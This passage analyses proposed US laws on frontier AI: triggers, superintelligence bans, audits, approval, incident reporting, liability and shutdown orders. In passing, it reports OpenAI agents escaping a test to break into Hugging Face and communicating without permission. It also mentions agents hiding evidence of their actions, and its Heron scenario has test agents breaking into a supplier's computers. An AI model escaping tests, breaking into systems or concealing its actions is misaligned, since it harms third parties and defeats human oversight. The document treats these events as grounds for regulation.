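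Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's, and argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that developers measure it after the first stage of training, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. He compared models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's AECI index:

| Model | Loss after the first stage | AECI score |
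|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical to one another | 130, 133 and 140 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. o3 also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which is about a year and a half of progress at the rate METR found for Anthropic's models before October 2025, yet the two models' losses barely differed. The comparison is rough because companies measure loss on different data and the testers used different setups for some models. But Mowshowitz found the same pattern in OpenAI's figures, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart.

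Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. Ifeng's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as capable. His third objection is that a limit on the first stage would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

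Kaplan would also track finished models' overall abilities, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and a limit based on Anthropic's own index would give Anthropic some control over how the limit is measured. But the scores support Kaplan's main objection. Pachocki's proposal was also broader than the objections suggest, because he wanted limits based on other measurements as well as loss. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work of developing new models, and progress in monitoring them, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

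Loss may be most useful to a committee as an early warning. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. Improvement on measures of ability has not sped up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. An agency that received such figures every quarter could ask about a sudden drop before the company released a model.

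### How bills define superintelligence

A bill that bans superintelligence needs an especially precise definition of it, because a mistake could outlaw a useful product. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Sanders described it differently when he announced the bill, calling it a mind "smarter than any human" that can operate independently beyond human control (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

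The bill's definition uses "or" where Sanders's description uses "and", so the bill would outlaw a brilliant system that people could reliably shut down, even though such a system would be legal under his description.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defines a superintelligence as a system that can work on its own for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. A system with only two of these abilities would not qualify unless someone could easily modify it to have the third.

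Neither definition is easy to test. Chess programs have beaten every human for decades, so a test of whether a system "exceeds human cognitive ability" must specify which tasks count and which humans to compare it with. A system that matches an average adult at most tasks would arrive much sooner than one that beats the best expert at each. Brockman said in September that OpenAI's new Astra model might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported.

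The Sanders–Casar bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to the text quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six such traits and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with at least one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

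Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that current systems already have these traits. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed, and people could argue over whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But "automate" has no such qualifier, and Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August.

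The objection is strong. The sponsors may well want to cover today's most advanced systems, since they also propose a pause in advanced development. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes that pause as temporary and gives no end date for the ban. Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and could accept a pause of several years, but he opposed the proposal in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) because he thought a permanent ban went too far.

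The sponsors could narrow the trait to cover only systems that do most of a developer's research without a person checking the results, but they would need a reliable way to measure how much of the research a system does this way. Casar now wants a shorter bill against *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that builds better AI. The current bill uses that phrase only once and doesn't define it, so the shorter bill would have to.

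### Models anyone can download

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so that anyone can run and change it. Suppose a small company downloads a model that took 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^22 to teach it to hack. If a law counts only the company's own computing, the company falls short of California's threshold of 10^26 by a factor of 10,000. If the law also counts the original training, every hobbyist who adjusts the model becomes a frontier developer. A revenue threshold would probably miss both the company and the hobbyists.

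It therefore makes more sense for a rule to cover the original developer before it publishes the model, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A rule triggered by a model's capabilities would work if the tests included what other people could do to the model after publication, such as removing its safeguards.

Even a well-designed trigger would provide limited time before foreign models caught up. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on a hacking index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Congress can regulate American companies that offer such a model, but it has little power over the developer or over downloads from abroad. The Sanders–Casar bill would reach further because it covers possession. Under the bill, an American who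 kept a copy of GLM-5.3 might be breaking the law if the model has the hacking trait.

### Models that never leave the company

A rule that applies only after a system is sold or publicly released would miss the OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Developers could also respond by keeping their strongest models in-house for longer, where outsiders know least about them.

California's compute trigger applies from the start of training, so it can cover a company before anyone uses the model. The Sanders–Casar bill expressly covers internal deployment. A company-level trigger can do the same if the law applies to every model the company trains or runs, including unfinished versions. That could include hundreds of small experimental models, so the law might exempt those trained with too little computing power to matter. It would then need a separate rule for small models that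 copy a larger model's abilities.

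## What a rule could require and how it would be enforced

Once a committee has decided which developers a law covers, it has to decide what they must do. The lightest duty is to publish information, and the heaviest is a ban on building a certain kind of system. Stricter duties can prevent more harm, but the regulator needs more knowledge and more staff to enforce them well.

| Requirement | What the regulator must know | What it must be able to do | How it could fail |
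|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What a complete disclosure contains | Punish false or missing statements | Companies publish vague promises |
| Incident reporting | Which events count, and when a company learned of them | Receive reports securely and warn others | Companies avoid looking for incidents, or bury serious ones among trivial ones |
| Outside audit | Whether an auditor is competent and independent | License auditors and remove bad ones | Companies choose lenient auditors |
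| Evaluation by government | How to test the newest models | Hire testers and protect secret material | The tests miss a danger, or someone steals a model from the government |
| Approval before release | What result is good enough | Decide in time and defend the decision in court | The agency approves a dangerous model or holds back a safe one |
| Limits on research or computing power | How a company uses its computers | Inspect data centers and accounts | Companies relabel their research |
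| Prohibition | Which systems are illegal | Find hidden projects and stop them | The ban covers useful systems, or development moves abroad |

### Publishing safety rules and reporting incidents

Many governments have started with disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and how it will respond to them. U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026. Their original bill would have required large developers to follow their published frameworks and to explain in them how they decide whether to use a model internally. Trahan has since revised the bill.

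The July text let a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, set minimum requirements to keep companies from writing weak frameworks.

Incident reports show regulators what went wrong in practice. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. California's law also allows 15 days for most incidents, and New York's allows 72 hours.

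The date from which a reporting deadline is counted matters a great deal. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents on July 20, so a 15-day limit starting then would have expired on August 4, after the company had already publicly disclosed the break-in. But in late May, an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission. If a law counted that as an incident and counted the team's knowledge as the company's, OpenAI would have had to report it by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

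The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the break-in. It excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test when they escaped. OpenAI could also argue that the bill applies only to technology a company makes available to others and earns money from, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased prototype. The bill's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The July FRONTIER text would have fit the case better because it listed loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident and set no minimum amount of damage.

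A very broad definition of "incident" would flood the agency with reports of blocked attempts and minor errors. Congress could require a prompt report for each serious incident and a monthly count of the rest.

### Private auditors and government testers

The July FRONTIER text required large developers to undergo annual *compliance audits*, which check whether a company follows its framework. It defined large developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending also needed an *adequacy assessment*, in which a licensed *independent verification organization* judges whether the framework is good enough.

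Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers would work better. Competition could improve verifiers' methods, but a developer that picks its own verifier can choose a lenient one. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This rule would discourage lenient reviews but also give verifiers a reason to list every conceivable weakness.

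Under the text's standard, a model was safe if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects $50 billion in benefits from a model that might cause $1 trillion in damage. The model passes if the chance of that damage is 1%, because the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 6%, which raises the expected loss to $60 billion. Nobody can measure that chance precisely enough to tell 1% from 6%, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgment.

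Government testers have less reason to please a developer. Senator Mark Warner proposed in July that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the Senate that Congress should require embedded evaluations earlier, while companies develop models and use them internally, and should make companies preserve the models' written reasoning, Roll Call reported.

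The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run the tests. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and *model weights* (the model's parameters) on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day, but one that cooperated could release its model whatever the test results. The tests are meant to give Congress evidence for a permanent system, which the department would recommend within 360 days.

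Collecting the weights of several companies' best models in one place would make the Energy Department a prime target for spies. The department has long experience protecting nuclear secrets, but testing models on the companies' own computers would avoid some of the risk.

### Approval before release

Under an approval law, a developer cannot put a model on the market until an agency or its delegate approves it. The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require this. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

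An approval law makes the developer show that a model is safe enough, while most other laws make the government show that it is dangerous. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. If nobody knows whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the developer can release it under a disclosure law but must wait under an approval law.

Congress also has to decide what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let models through without testing them. If it counts as refusal, developers will have to wait until the backlog clears, and officials will come under pressure to favor companies with connections in the White House. As a compromise, Congress could let developers release a model to a small number of customers until the agency finishes.

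Approval for public release does not cover the months when a company's own staff use a model. The draft SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would therefore have government evaluators inside each company test models before internal or external use. It would also require models to meet government safety standards. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors within the companies were one of the most promising suggestions, though his bill relies on verification organizations instead of government testers.

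### Limits on computing power for AI research

A rule could also slow the development of new models. Kokotajlo proposed to the Senate that AI companies cut the share of their computing power used for AI research and development from about half to, for example, 10%. Kokotajlo wanted the rest to go to safety research, useful products and lower prices for customers.

Suppose a company uses 500,000 of its million chips for research. The limit would cut that to 100,000. If the pace of research were proportional to computing power, it would fall to a fifth. If it rose only with the square root of computing power, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first, it would fall to about 45%. If the company doubled its total number of chips every year, it would have 500,000 for research again after about two years and four months. A limit on the share therefore makes research slower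 than it would be with no limit, but research can still speed up as the company adds chips.

To enforce the limit, a regulator would need to know what every large group of chips was doing. Companies could relabel their research, and some work is hard to classify. Better monitoring, for example, makes a model safer but can also make it more useful for research. Inspectors would need computer logs and staff interviews in addition to electricity bills.

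Kokotajlo suggested judging whether a slowdown is real by whether progress toward automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic visibly slows. A company would find that hard to fake for long, but estimates as imprecise as METR's for Anthropic would show only a large change.

The SAFE draft comes closest to Kokotajlo's proposal. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a specified amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

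A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track the extent to which AI systems do AI research on their own. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. A regulator would need the same data to set a limit, though monitoring alone would not slow anyone down.

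### Banning a kind of system

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest. According to Sanders's office, it would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. It would ban superintelligence permanently. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face "the corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and say they are holding developers to their own earlier promises to stop if they could not build AI safely.

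Harsh penalties deter people only if the government is reasonably likely to catch them. A data center reveals little from the outside, so the agency would depend heavily on informants and chip records. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from existing models and have to confirm that they were gone, but a model's failure to show an ability in a test is weak evidence that the ability is gone.

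The bill makes it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Until other countries agreed, a ban would apply only to people subject to US law.

### Six proposals compared

The table uses the bill texts for the Hawley–Blumenthal and Kill Switch bills, the sponsors' summary for the ban, and mainly the comparison by Hashim and colleagues for the other three. "Not reported" means that comparison does not cover the point.

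| Proposal | Main duty | Who decides | Power to block a model | Liability to victims | State laws | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Evaluation by independent verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards | New regulator in Commerce | Yes | Not reported | Stronger ones survive | Under the July text, agency rules in 180 days and company frameworks after a year |
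| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before release, using independent verifiers | New regulator in Commerce | Yes | Not reported | Stronger ones survive | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests and standards before internal or public use | New regulator in Commerce | Yes | Developers pay for models' unintended actions against third parties | Stronger ones survive | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months |
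| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Take part in tests and hand over materials | Energy Department | Only if the developer does not cooperate | No provision | No provision | Testing program within 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Be able to shut models down, and report incidents | Homeland Security | Shutdown orders after an incident | No provision | Overrides public-records laws only | First rules within 90 days |
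| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Do not build superintelligence, and pause advanced development | New cabinet-level agency | Yes | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Immediate pause |

None of these is law. SAFE is still a discussion draft that its sponsors have not formally introduced. Bills already introduced will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. Senator John Kennedy was preparing a kill-switch bill, but senators did not expect his bill, Hawley's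 or Sanders's to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, a day after the SAFE draft appeared, so neither has had time to advance. SAFE is the only one of the three Commerce Department bills with a Republican sponsor. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision, though she says they are still talking. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own outline of six principles for laws on catastrophic risk and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

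The biggest change in 2026 concerned state laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override state laws.

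The two representatives turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act within seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. That version still sought uniform national standards to avoid what its sponsors saw as a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, all three Commerce Department bills let states go further than the federal rules. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". Developers may therefore have to satisfy several regulators, but a weak federal law would not override a stronger one in California.

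### The White House Accord and Anthropic's draft

The companies have made some similar commitments without a law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and describes layers of controls and audits. Its signatories have until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported in December that the deadline applies to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

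This timeline is much shorter than the 18 months before most of SAFE would take effect. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have little to audit against except each company's own rules. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure but not a fine. In January, a committee could ask each company which auditors it hired, what they may see, and who can fire them.

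Anthropic has drafted a bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a model posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage before it could block a release. Neely gives the company some credit because a court can enforce this test, but warns that companies tend to set standards they can meet.

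Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft's requirement to prove to a judge that the danger is imminent matters more than its numerical thresholds, because the July FRONTIER text also defined catastrophic risk as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. If testers thought a model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster within a year, many people would want to delay it, but a judge might well decide that the danger was not imminent. The government already has a faster method in export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

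Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. After the criticism, the company said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In that reply, the company addressed the objection about states but not the one about judges. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from a vindictive official, which Anthropic had reason to worry about after June. Congress could provide much of the same protection by letting the agency act first and giving the company a quick appeal.

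### Who pays after an accident

Under *negligence* law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged the Senate to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Suppose a developer runs a test with a 10% chance that an agent will escape and do $40 million of damage to another company. The expected harm is $4 million. An extra barrier would halve the chance, reducing the expected harm by $2 million, but it costs $3 million. A reasonable developer could leave out the barrier, so a court would probably find no negligence and the victim would bear the loss.

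Strict liability would make the developer pay the $40 million. The developer would still not buy the barrier, because it costs more than it saves. But if the test is worth only $3 million to the developer, it would cancel the test, since the expected bill is $4 million. Strict liability can therefore discourage an activity that is too risky even when done carefully.

Strict liability also makes the victim's case easier. To prove negligence over an AI agent, the victim would need the developer's logs, an expert to interpret them and an accepted idea of what careful developers do. Under strict liability, the victim still has to show whose agent caused the harm, which can be difficult if the agent hid evidence of its actions.

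Criminal hacking laws have a different problem because prosecutors must prove intent. OpenAI's staff apparently did not want their agents to attack Hugging Face, and the law does not treat the agents as people who can commit crimes. Ohm said that legislators wrote intent requirements with human offenders in mind.

Hawley announced a bill in September that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. The criminal provision would cover someone who sends an agent to rob a bank, but would less clearly cover a developer whose agent breaks into one against instructions.

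Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that you knew about, which is harder to prove than negligence. Hawley's bill would therefore be most useful to victims who can obtain internal warnings. If it replaced ordinary negligence law instead of adding to it, some victims would be worse off than they are now. The liability rule in the SAFE draft avoids the problem of intent because it applies to a model's unintended actions. Trahan has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

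Congress would also have to decide whether passing an audit protects a company from lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes making this protection, called a *safe harbor*, a blanket one, because liability for severe harm means a company faces consequences for neglecting its other duties. A company that could not be sued after passing an audit would have less reason to fix a problem the auditor missed.

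### Whether damages can slow a race

Kokotajlo doubts that liability is enough. A reader who watched the hearing commented under the published testimony that, in Kokotajlo's view, liability is necessary, but the rewards for building human-level AI first are too large and penalties come too long after the harm.

A hypothetical example supports his argument. A company believes that the winner of the race will gain $500 billion. Skipping three months of safety work would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 35%, which is worth $25 billion. It would also add two percentage points to the chance of an accident costing $100 billion, so the expected damages are $2 billion. If the company would not have to pay for five years and discounts future costs by 10% a year, those damages are worth only about $1.2 billion today. The company would therefore skip the work unless the accident would cost about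 $2 trillion, which few companies could pay.

The objection is much weaker for ordinary precautions. Suppose the same company could spend $10 million to keep its tests off the internet, which would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. The precaution would save $20 million in expected damages, or about $12 million after the same five-year discount, so the company would take it if it expected to lose in court.

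Liability can therefore encourage companies to take cheap precautions, but it is a poor way to make them slow down. Compulsory insurance would make them pay part of the cost before any accident, through premiums. But insurers have little data for setting those premiums, and even a few billion dollars would be small compared with the $25 billion gain. A committee that wants to slow the race has to limit the research directly.

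### Whistleblowers and testers

Regulators often learn about problems from employees before a company reports them. Kokotajlo told the Senate that he left OpenAI partly to speak more freely. Whistleblower protection lets people report a danger without first giving up their jobs.

California's law forbids developers to punish employees who are responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report certain dangers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. A federal law could also cover other engineers, contractors and outside testers, who may see a problem first. Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the Kill Switch Act mentions whistleblowers. Congress could copy the reward rule in securities law, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the money the government collects in large cases.

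Such protection helps only if employees recognize a danger, and the OpenAI team that saw agents communicating in May might not have realized how serious it was. A false or spiteful report can also waste investigators' time. Even an honest report may contain trade secrets, so the law should name a secure office that is allowed to receive such reports.

An agency that tests or approves models needs far more people than one that collects reports. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a rule requiring assessment before release constrains companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that because there are about five frontier developers, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new industry of private assessors.

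As a rough estimate, suppose five developers each release a model every two months, or 30 models a year. Anthropic's Jack Clark told the House in 2025 that a team would need a month to check one outside model for a hidden trigger. Checking all 30 would take two and a half teams a full year. If a full review took ten times as much work and each team had six people, the agency would need 150 testers. With only 75, it would fall 15 models further behind each year unless it made its reviews less thorough.

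### Emergency orders

An emergency power lets the government act before a normal review is finished. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security secretary could order a company to restrict or shut down a model after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court.

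The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records. This would have helped the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The bill includes measures to limit the harm from a shutdown. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. It could also require companies to move users to a backup system or an earlier version, which a hospital that relied on a model might need more than a warning.

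Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers, which earns $500 million a year from its AI. It is only about 15% of the daily revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year, which might decide to pay rather than comply. A penalty set as a share of revenue would affect both equally.

The secretary could use this power only after an incident. Almost as soon as it became law, the SAFE draft would let the Commerce secretary halt dangerous models, and Jacobs's office says the power is limited to a serious and immediate danger. An emergency power with a looser standard could stop a disaster earlier but would be easier to abuse.

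### Planning for revision

AI changes too quickly for Congress to write permanent rules with confidence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would end its testing program after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the Energy Department would update its recommendations every year. An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a bad rule, but it also means a good rule can lapse if Congress is too busy to renew it.

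Homeland Security would update the Kill Switch Act's definitions every year. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Under Secretary would review the requirements for frameworks every year and the thresholds for coverage every two years, but could only raise the thresholds. As developers learned to build powerful models with less computing, the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds to keep them covered. A better clause would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the thresholds, with published reasons and enough notice for companies to prepare.

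### One model under two laws

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron. Under the disclosure law, it must publish its safety framework and report incidents within 15 days. Under the approval law, it needs permission to release Heron to the public but does not have to report incidents.

| Date | Event | Under the disclosure law | Under the approval law |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training begins | The company publishes its framework | No duty yet |
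| April | Staff start using Heron | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| May | Agents in an internal test break into a supplier's computers, and staff notice on June 1 | The agency learns by June 16 | The agency may not learn of it |
| July | Heron is ready | The company releases it | The agency tests it for two months |
| September | A customer's agent could use the same method against a hospital | The attack shuts down the hospital's booking system | The attack happens only if the testers missed the flaw |

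The supplier suffers under either law, because neither covers internal use before the break-in. The hospital does better under the approval law if the testers find the flaw, because it escapes the attack. If they have a 60% chance of finding it, there is a 40% chance that the company releases Heron in September, the attack comes later, and the company can tell the court that the government approved the model.

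Other developers do better under the disclosure law because the agency can warn them in June that agents have found a new way out of a test. Under the approval law, they may repeat the mistake. If Heron had had no flaw, customers would have gotten it two months sooner under the disclosure law.

A law with both duties would help the testers, because the June report would show them where to look. If that raised their chance of finding the flaw from 60% to 90%, the hospital's risk would fall from 40% to 10%. To protect the supplier as well, the agency would have to test Heron in April, before the staff began using it.
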